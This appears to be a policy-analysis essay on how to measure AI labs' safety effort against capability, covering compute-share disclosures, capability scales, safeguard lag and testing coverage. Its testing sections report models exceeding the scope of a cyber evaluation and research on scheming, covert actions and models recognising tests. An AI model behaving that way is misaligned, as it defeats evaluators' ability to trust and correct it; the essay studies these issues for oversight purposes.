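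A floor of this kind avoids the weakness of OpenAI's pledge, because the required amount rises with the company's compute. It also has some support from Gan's model, in which a regulator who commits to constant shares before knowing how safety research works does almost as well as one who knew from the start. The exception is when safety work also advances capability, which is a problem for any rule about shares. Requiring the research to be "transparent" presumably helps, since a lab would find it harder to relabel capability work as safety if outsiders could inspect it.

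Dean and Larsen describe how a company could prove its shares. It would log every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the person who started it and the code and data involved. It would convert different kinds of chips into a common unit, then have AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. They give an invented example of such a disclosure:

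| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 21% |
| Idle | 7% |

A spokesman and a critic could cite this same disclosure for safety shares ranging from 4 to 11 percent. Non-capability research, counted here as safety research, is 4 percent of all compute, or 8 percent with the misuse filters included. It is 5.9 percent of research compute, or 11 percent if the filters are added to both the safety work and the total. Dean and Larsen also count about 2 percentage points of customer compute as capability work because it feeds back into training, which raises the capability share to 66 percent of all compute.

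To let readers check the sorting, they suggest that the company describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute went to capability work, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. Both figures assume that a reader would recognize a mislabeled project from its description, but a company trying to hide one would make that difficult.

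Dean and Larsen admit that a determined company could cheat the basic version of their method, for example by running capability work on chips outside the system. They argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose, verifying a slowdown that cuts capability research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, but it is much less useful for checking safety floors. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, it is larger than the whole share Anthropic seems to have used for safety research in its sample week, and an auditor could not tell whether a lab had raised its safety share from 4 to 6 percent or left it unchanged.

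They also want the disclosure to go through a channel with penalties for false reporting. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish, and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. An executive who would exaggerate in a blog post might be more careful in a filing to investors.

### When AI systems do the safety research

Gan used Claude to derive and check the paper's algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. A count of safety staff would include Gan, an economist, but not Claude's work.

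In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents work on an alignment problem for a total of about 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. For comparison, two human researchers spent a week on the same problem. At 40 hours each, they worked 80 hours, and if a researcher costs $1 million a year, their week cost about $40,000. The agents worked ten times as many hours, but their contribution was less than half of the humans' when measured in dollars and zero when measured in staff. Agent-hours are no better as a measure, since a lab can double them by running twice as many agents on work that produces nothing useful.

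By August, Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic uses, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. The figures cover all AI research and development, with no separate figure for safety.

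Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems. In one future the paper considers, people still choose the direction of research, but a company of 100 people does the work of one with 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Five safety researchers in such a company might do the work of 5,000 but would still be 5 percent of the staff.

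Compute measures include some of the safety work done by AI systems, because those systems run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues separate the compute used to run them from the compute used for experiments, and ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running models. If a company published the same breakdown for safety work alone, outsiders could see whether AI agents were adding to its safety staff or replacing them.

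But compute can also understate effort. Suppose an older model uses 400 chip-hours to carry out a safety study and its successor uses 100. A lab that switches to the newer model can do the same study with a quarter of the compute. If it gives the spare chips to capability research, safety's share of its compute falls even though it does as much safety work as before.

The same agents also speed up capability research, so the ratio could move either way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz summarizes METR's estimate that capability at Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks research done by AI probably explains most of the increase.

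Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the explanation. He points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Once he accounts for that compute, AI's own share of the acceleration drops from METR's 80 percent to less than half. He borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

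$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute})^{0.45}$$

The formula describes capability progress, but it can also serve as a rough guide to safety research. Suppose AI quadruples the labor available for capability research. In each row below, the lab employs the same people as before.

| Case | Capability progress | Safety progress | Safety relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
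| AI quadruples safety labor as well | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | unchanged |
| AI only doubles safety labor | 2.1 times | 1.5 times | down 32% |
| AI quadruples both, but only capability research gets four times the compute | 4 times | 2.1 times | down 46% |
| AI quadruples both, and safety depends more on labor (exponent of 0.8) | 2.1 times | 3.0 times | up 41% |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry about the case in the second row. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, they suggest that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. An agent can see at once whether it has improved a model's coding score, but if it is trying to make a model honest, it may be fooled by a model that hides its misbehavior. People would then have to check more of the work, and their time is already short. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

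The third row follows from Tadepalli's argument. When AI labor is plentiful, chips limit how many ideas a lab can test, so a safety team with many agents but little compute will have more ideas than it can test. The share of compute that goes to safety research would then matter more than it did when researchers were scarce.

The last row is more hopeful. Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on expertise than on chips suggests that extra labor would help that research more than it helps capability research, provided the agents have the expertise. If they are good at writing code but poor at judging whether an alignment argument is sound, the second row is more accurate.

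Outside evaluators could find out which row describes a real lab, though they might not be able to publish the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

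Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, including how companies divide their compute, and perhaps publish only industry totals. That would protect trade secrets, but the public could not tell whether a fall in the industry's safety share came from careless companies or, as with Lab A and Lab B, from a change in which companies were growing.

Of 14 proposed metrics, several relate directly to the ratio of safety to capability work. Researcher headcount and the distribution of compute are the easiest to collect, and outsiders can estimate both. Another is the capital share, the part of research spending that goes to things like compute instead of wages. Tom's Hardware estimates that compute already accounts for roughly three-fifths of Anthropic's research spending. As that fraction rises, a staff count will miss more of the effort.

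None of those metrics would show how much AI helps safety researchers compared with capabilities researchers. To measure this, Chan and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on both kinds of research and asking staff in both groups how much faster they work with AI. Surveys are easy to run, but people can misjudge their own speed. A randomized trial, in which some researchers do a set of tasks with AI and others do them without, is better but more expensive.

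Suppose such a trial found that AI cut a typical safety task from 20 hours to 10 and a typical capability task from 20 hours to 5. Safety researchers would get twice as much done per hour, and capability researchers four times as much. Safety research would fall behind even if its shares of headcount and budget stayed the same, and the lab would have to double its safety hours to keep pace.

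## Safety effort divided by capability

Money and compute are inputs to an AI system, and capability is the output. A developer can spend more without building anything more dangerous, and a better training method can produce a far stronger model at the same cost. Dividing safety effort by capability therefore reflects critics' concerns more closely than dividing it by a research budget. This requires a measure of capability, and researchers commonly use METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index or training compute.

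### How the three scales work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR pays skilled engineers and researchers to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

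The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

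The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. No model has taken every test, and old tests become too easy, so the index links models through the tests they share. Epoch fits this formula to the scores:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\right)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. $\alpha_b$ is unrelated to the hazard exponent $\alpha$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half.

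Analysts can estimate training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, without testing the model. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, though Epoch has little data on closed models since early 2025.

Training compute is a poor guide to capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. A safety team that only kept up with training compute would not be accounting for these efficiency gains.

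### The same staff on different scales

McAleese estimates that 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, a 2.75-fold rise. GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, can represent the frontier at roughly those dates. Epoch scores them at 125.7 and 150.0. METR's January 2026 estimates of their 50 percent time horizons, based on a larger set of tasks, are 3.5 and 214 minutes.

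| Measure of capability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Growth | Safety staff per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 125.7 | 150.0 | 1.2 times | up 130% |
| Epoch index minus 100 | 25.7 | 50.0 | 1.9 times | up 41% |
| Epoch index minus 120 | 5.7 | 30.0 | 5.3 times | down 48% |
| Training compute, on the trend | – | – | 28 to 49 times | down 90% to 94% |
| 50 percent time horizon, minutes | 3.5 | 214 | 61 times | down about 95% |

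In the top row, the number of safety workers per index point rose from 3.2 to 7.3, which looks like impressive progress. In the bottom row, the number per minute of horizon fell from 114 to 5. Both rows use the same worker counts and the same two models.

The dates of the staff counts and the models match only roughly. If the staff counts are three years apart, the field grew about 2.3-fold in the 29 months between the two models, not 2.75-fold. Staff per index point would then have risen about 90 percent, and staff per minute of horizon would have fallen 96 percent. The compute row uses the general trend, not figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5. With the better training methods that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the fall in that row would be about 99 percent, provided that savings measured on GPT-2 also hold for much larger models.

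Errors in the time horizon are large, but too small to reverse the fall in safety staff per minute of horizon. METR's FAQ still lists GPT-5 at about 137 minutes, which would make the fall 93 percent. METR (2026) reports that correcting a modeling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. If GPT-4's true horizon were twice METR's estimate and GPT-5's were half, the horizon would still have grown 15-fold and staff per minute would have fallen 82 percent.

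### Why the index can't be a denominator

The second and third rows of the table come from subtracting a constant from the Epoch index, which is valid because the index has no natural zero. Epoch scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, GPT-4 would have scored 25.7, as in the second row, and the models themselves would be no different.

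The test data don't determine where zero falls on the capability scale or how large a point is. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every $\alpha_b$ also leaves them unchanged. The formula belongs to a family that psychologists use to score exams. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that ability in these models can in theory run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so the scale has no lowest value to use as zero.

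Temperature works the same way. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same two days are 68°F and 50°F, and 68 is only 36 percent more than 50. According to a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab, measuring means assigning numbers so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things measured. We can divide the numbers even when the result doesn't match any relation among the things. An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero, while a ratio scale, such as length or money, has equal steps and a true zero. Dividing safety staff by a capability score makes sense only if the score is on a ratio scale.

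In this example, staff per point stays unchanged if the zero is set at about 112, the score of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. With a lower zero, safety effort grew faster than capability, and with a higher one it grew more slowly.

The index can still support some comparisons, because differences between scores don't depend on where the scale's zero is set. GPT-5 is 24.3 points above GPT-4 wherever the zero is. Rates of progress are calculated from differences, so METR could sensibly use the index to estimate how much progress at Anthropic had sped up.

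An analyst could divide safety effort by the points the best model gains in a year instead of by its score. If the world does 500 person-years of safety work in a year when the best model gains 8 points, and 700 in a year when it gains 14, safety work per point gained falls 20 percent, from 62.5 person-years to 50. Moving the capability scale's zero point wouldn't change this result. This measure suits the view that each advance is dangerous in itself, as in Jones's Russian roulette model. It would mislead if the danger comes mainly from models already in use, because the ratio would be infinite in a year without progress, however many dangerous models people were running.

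Epoch says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. He says scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because every benchmark measures capability indirectly and with distortion. If he is right, the measure based on points gained also fails, and scores can only be used to rank models.

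Epoch also noticed that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the figure was nearer 4 points. The index therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of doublings. If the horizon grew a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, an index of 150 would rise by something like 40 to 50 points, or about a third. Safety staff would then have to grow by about a third to keep pace with the index, but a thousandfold to keep pace with the horizon.

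### What a minute of time horizon means for safety work

Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that GPT-5's time horizon is 61 times GPT-4's, and to divide safety effort by the horizon. But the result shows whether safety effort is sufficient only if the work needed grows in proportion to the horizon, and there is little reason to think it does.

As agents improve, people may spend more or less time correcting them. One of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon work, writing for METR (2026), warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A better agent might need help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take people longer to sort out. If a team now steps in 40 times a week for an hour each time, it spends 40 hours. After a doubling, it might step in only 20 times, which would take 60 hours at three hours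 each or 30 hours at an hour and a half each.

Danger from misuse doesn't rise in proportion to the horizon either. Suppose an attack would take a human expert ten hours, and an agent's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal its horizon divided by the length of the task. An agent with GPT-4's horizon would then succeed 0.6 percent of the time, and one with GPT-5's horizon 26 percent of the time. That 61-fold increase in horizon makes the attack 45 times as likely to succeed, but a further tenfold increase only triples the chance, to 78 percent. Longer and more damaging attacks would also become feasible, so the total danger could still grow quickly, though not necessarily in proportion to the horizon.

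The 50 percent success threshold is arbitrary for safety purposes as well. An attacker who can try ten times may need only a 26 percent chance of success per attempt, because at least one of ten independent attempts would then work 95 percent of the time. The attempts may be far from independent, however, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. A company that wants an AI monitor to catch nearly every bad action needs roughly 99 percent reliability, and METR says it has too few tasks to estimate a horizon at that level.

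Single estimates can also be very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Dividing the 1,100 safety workers by that horizon gives about 4 workers per minute, with a range of about 1 to 10 across the interval. Horizons of months or years would be even harder to interpret, because most projects of that length involve other people, and METR's suite had no tasks in which an agent works with a person over several exchanges.

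Some critics think the horizon has grown faster than AI's ability to do real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI to show that the length of real research task its systems could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A horizon based on everyday work would presumably have grown less since GPT-4, so safety effort would have fallen less far behind it.

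Agents do worse on messy tasks, and real work is messy. That is less reassuring for some dangers than for others. Breaking into a computer, for example, has a clear test of success, so it is more like a benchmark than most office work is.

METR has moved toward messier tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest evaluations in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The title also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve exponentially at some things but were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

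Designing such tests is safety work. If models are getting much better at coding but still can't design a useful evaluation, the growth in capability adds more to the safety problem than to the labor available to work on it. That supports Chan and colleagues' worry that AI will speed up safety research less than capability research. But this is only one task, and the models may have been close to useful at it.

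### Which capability to divide by

The time horizon and the Epoch index are both meant to measure general ability, but most of the harms people fear require particular skills. For example, a model's mathematics olympiad results don't matter to someone planning a cyberattack. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones for a related reason, because AI could improve quickly at optimizing its own training without improving much at other work.

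A single model's skills vary widely across fields. When METR applied its method beyond software, it found similar time horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cautions that the data behind many of these benchmarks are weaker than in the original research.

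Even a single upgrade can affect skills unevenly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56 percent on one coding benchmark and Fable 5.2 scored 70 percent. On a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 28 to 65 percent. Because the tests differ, the larger rise in score isn't necessarily a larger gain in skill, but averaging the two would hide whichever gain mattered for a particular danger.

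Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points below Astra on the general index but beat it in software engineering with 167. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field's index to the same level as the general index, so the indexes can compare models within a field but can't show which field is advancing fastest. If cybersecurity skill improved much faster than other skills for two years, the scaling would remove much of the evidence.

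The cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can build an exploit, a way to turn a known software weakness into an attack. On that evidence, Epoch concludes that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. A real attack also requires finding the weakness. A single cyber score would combine the two skills, even though a developer could be well prepared for one and not the other.

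Biological capability is harder to measure on a scale. For its latest models, Anthropic had teams of experts produce plans with the model's help and asked graders how long the work would have taken without it. The graders estimated 15 working days for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the Anthropic text quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Days of expert work saved have a true zero, so effort can be divided by them. If Anthropic's effort on biological safeguards had grown by a quarter from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, effort per day saved would have fallen by 30 percent. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Saving someone 15 days on a plan that can't work may add very little danger, so the falling ratio could be harmless until feasibility improves.

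The safety effort in the numerator has to address the capability in the denominator. A ratio for cyber capability, for example, should count people working on cyber risks, not all 1,100 safety workers. Ratios for particular dangers are the most useful kind, but they are also the hardest to calculate. McAleese's technical list has only 21 people at organizations he classes as AI security, and it has no category for biology. Developers' own security and safeguards teams do much of the work on these dangers, and outsiders can't easily count them by subject.

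### Measuring the lag in months

An analyst can avoid many of these problems by counting the months between the appearance of a dangerous capability and the arrival of a tested safeguard against it, instead of dividing effort by capability. This lag has a true zero and can be compared across hacking and biology without a common scale of skill. Like Carlsmith's difference between the safety range and the frontier, it measures whether protection arrived rather than how much anyone spent on it.

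Anthropic's delayed Mythos models are one documented case of safeguards lagging behind capability. According to Amodei, the company had the models in February 2026 and stronger safeguards against hacking by June, a lag of about four months.

Because Anthropic waited, the general public faced no gap in protection. It helps to separate the lag from the exposure, which is the time people can use a capability before a safeguard exists. If $A$ is the date the capability appears, $R$ the date of release and $S$ the date the safeguard is ready, then

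$$\text{lag} = S - A, \qquad \text{exposure} = \max(0,\; S - R)$$

If Anthropic had released the models in April and added the safeguards in June, the lag would still have been four months, but the exposure would have been two months. Shortening the lag requires faster safety work, whereas a company can reduce exposure just by delaying release. Some outsiders had early access. METR added a preview of Mythos to its chart on May 8, and Anthropic's own staff presumably used the models throughout.

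Four months is also a longer time in a fast-moving field. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, then during a lag of $L$ months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the frontier's horizon would grow by 49 percent during a four-month lag before a safeguard arrived. More recently the doubling time has been about four months, so the horizon would double during the same lag. A safety team whose lag stayed constant would therefore fall further behind the frontier as the doubling time shortened.

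The start date is uncertain. Anthropic had the models in February, but the hacking skill may have emerged earlier in training, before anyone tested for it. A developer that tests late will record a late start, which makes its lag look shorter than it was. Any measure based on released models has the same problem, because the companies hold stronger ones in private.

The end date is no more certain. Releasing the models in June shows that Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough, but an outside test showing that they work would be stronger evidence. Safeguards also give no protection when they are switched off, as they were in Anthropic's testing incidents. A safeguard can also stop working after people learn how to get around it, and the timing should then start again.

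Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are a further complication because they are the same underlying model with different protections. According to the Hindustan Times article, Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Fable's safeguards arrived with the model, while the main protection for approved Mythos users is Anthropic's judgment about whom to approve, so no single date marks when protection began for both.

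The lag between a danger and its safeguard can't be measured if no one establishes when the danger began. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross CB-2, its second threshold for biological risk, but he complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it. If each model is modestly better than the last and the threshold is vague, a developer's models could become much more capable before the lag starts to count. It is better for the lag to be negative, meaning that the safeguard comes before the danger. Anthropic already has strict filters against biological weapons, so if they work, its protection is ahead of CB-2.

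Average response times can also mislead if they omit unfinished cases. Suppose researchers find tested safeguards for two dangerous capabilities after two and four months, and still have none for a third after fourteen. The average is three months for the finished cases, but about 6.7 months and rising if the unfinished one is included. A developer that reported only finished cases would therefore look faster if it left the hardest danger unaddressed.

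## Testing: hours, tasks and what they cover

Testing is the main way developers find out whether a model has dangerous skills or whether a safeguard works. A company that claims to test more than it used to could be counting days of testing before release, staff hours, test runs, compute, or the share of dangerous skills its tests cover. One of these measures can rise while another falls, as at the invented company below.

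| | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of testing before release | 182 | 14 | down 92% |
| Staff hours | 20,800 | 4,800 | down 77% |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 50,000 | 25 times |
| Compute cost | $100,000 | $5 million | 50 times |
| Dangerous abilities covered | 8 of 10 | 9 of 15 | from 80% to 60% |

The company used to have 20 testers working for half a year. It now has 60 working for two weeks, with software that runs most of the tests. The later model can also do more, so the number of abilities worth testing has grown from 10 to 15. Testing one more ability than before still leaves four more untested.

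Coverage comes closest to what people want to know about testing, but it depends on who writes the list. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three areas where the company says it has mature tests: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It names five more where OpenAI is still working out what to test, including models that copy themselves and models that deliberately underperform. That makes coverage three out of eight, or 38 percent. The same update removed persuasion from the framework, and counting it as a ninth area would lower coverage to 33 percent. A developer can therefore raise its coverage by shortening the list. A count also gives every area the same weight, although missing a model's ability to help with a bioweapon could be far worse than missing something else.

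### From months to days

The best-known evidence on testing time is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, with fewer resources than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testing time was six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models.

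To fit six months of work into one week, OpenAI would have needed 26 times as many testers. Even then, some of the work probably can't be split among more people, because testers learn from one attempt what to try next. Windows Central reports that GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into testing. A one-week test using the same methods might well have missed them.

METR, which tested o3 and o4-mini for OpenAI in 2025, had limited time with the models and expected that they could score higher "with more elicitation effort", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it better tools or instructions. Too little of it makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

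OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. That could be true even if every detail in the Financial Times report is right, since automation lets a company run more tests in fewer days. GPT-4 may also be an unfair baseline, because its testers presumably had to invent some methods that later teams could reuse. But automation doesn't explain why the people who spoke to the newspaper, some of them testers, thought the process had become less thorough.

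A short testing period is more of a concern if the company has already set the launch date. Windows Central also describes an earlier report that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, released in 2024, before its safety team had run the tests. In that situation, an extra week of testing would help only if the company was willing to delay the launch.

How useful a count of testing days is also depends on which version of the model the testers had. Developers often test checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former OpenAI technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Starting with an early checkpoint gives testers more days, but that version may lack some of the finished model's abilities. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses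 02* (2025) that outside testers of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Having both is better than having either alone, although the testers may have received the final candidates late.

In 2026, OpenAI listed three announcements in 29 days: an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7, a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, and the introduction of GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. If OpenAI kept up that pace and tested each model for six months, as it did GPT-4, it would have about a dozen models in testing at any one time. The dates don't show how long it tested any of these models, and OpenAI doesn't always ship on schedule. It postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, for example.

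The number of testing days just before release is also becoming a worse measure, because developers now do more testing earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. If a developer tests a model for ten days at each of five points in training and for ten more just before release, the model gets 60 days of testing, but this measure would count only ten. Unlike a test just before release, the earlier tests also protect against a model causing harm while the company is still training it or using it internally.

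### Why the same testing covers less of a stronger model

Testers try to set tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit keeps moving toward longer tasks. Someone has to build each task, check that it is solvable and fair, and work out how to grade it. This work takes much longer for a task that would take a person a week than for one that would take ten minutes.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of $B$ hours of expert time, and each task costs as many hours to build and grade as a skilled person would need to do it. If tasks start at $L_0$ hours and their length doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months the budget buys

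$$N(t) = \frac{B}{L_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}}$$

tasks. With 2,400 hours, tasks that start at 8 hours, and a doubling time of four months, the numbers are as follows.

| Month | Length of task | Tasks the budget buys | Failure rate that a perfect result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 300 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 150 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 32 hours | 75 | 3.9% |
| 12 | 64 hours | 37 | 7.8% |

After a year, the same budget covers an eighth as many tasks, so testing can rule out less misbehavior (last column). If a model behaves well on all 300 tasks, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves on no more than 1 percent of tasks like them. With 37 tasks, that limit rises to nearly 8 percent.

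A developer that doubled its testing budget over the year would have 75 tasks, a quarter of what it started with. To keep all 300, it would need 19,200 hours. If task length doubled every seven months instead, the original budget would still cover about 91 tasks. The example overstates the decline in one respect, because some useful tests can stay short, such as a question about how to grow a dangerous virus, which takes no longer to write than before.

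Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used earlier in 2026 would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls time horizons above that length unreliable. On those five tasks, a single success or failure moves the success rate by 20 percentage points. Repeating the attempts helps only partly, because a model often gets the same result on a task every time. The remedy is to write more long tasks. METR added some in its November update, but models will eventually outgrow those too.

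Running the tests is also getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found in November 2025 that the cost of running frontier benchmarks was growing by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. At those rates, a set of tests that costs $50,000 this year would cost $150,000 to $900,000 next year. If a developer quadrupled its compute budget for testing over that year, it could run a third more tests at the low end of the range and 78 percent fewer at the high end.

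Agents also need more testing because, as OpenAI explains, their performance depends partly on the environment they work in and on their "harness", the software that gives them tools and keeps track of their progress. Suppose testers spend 1,200 hours on a chatbot with one setup. If its successor can work with four sets of tools and three levels of permission, there are 12 setups, and the same 1,200 hours allow 100 for each. Testers can skip combinations that seem harmless, but an agent is most likely to surprise them in a combination they didn't expect.

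Tests of dangerous skills also need more safeguards as models improve. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute began a routine cyber evaluation on July 25, 2026, and told the company on August 3 that models from OpenAI and another lab had sometimes gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI's proposed changes include monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. These precautions are sensible, but they take hours that testers would otherwise spend finding out what the model can do.

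Some models can also recognize a test, which makes the results less informative. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming before it acted. Covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, fell from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent. OpenAI cautions that models may have become better at noticing when someone is evaluating them. In the extreme case, a model that recognized 97 percent of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, but as badly as before in the rest, would produce the same result. The training may well have worked, but more tests of the same kind wouldn't show how much of the improvement carries over to real use.

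### Cheap tests and small updates

Automation is the best reason to doubt that testing must fall behind. A developer that has built an automated test can run it thousands of times on each new model for the price of the compute. People then need to read only the results that look suspicious.

Suppose software runs 50,000 tests, and the model does something harmful in 50 of them. An AI grader flags 90 percent of the harmful results and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then read about 545 transcripts, 45 of them harmful. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 136 hours, compared with 12,500 hours to read all 50,000. This ninetyfold reduction is large enough to outweigh the loss in the worked example above.

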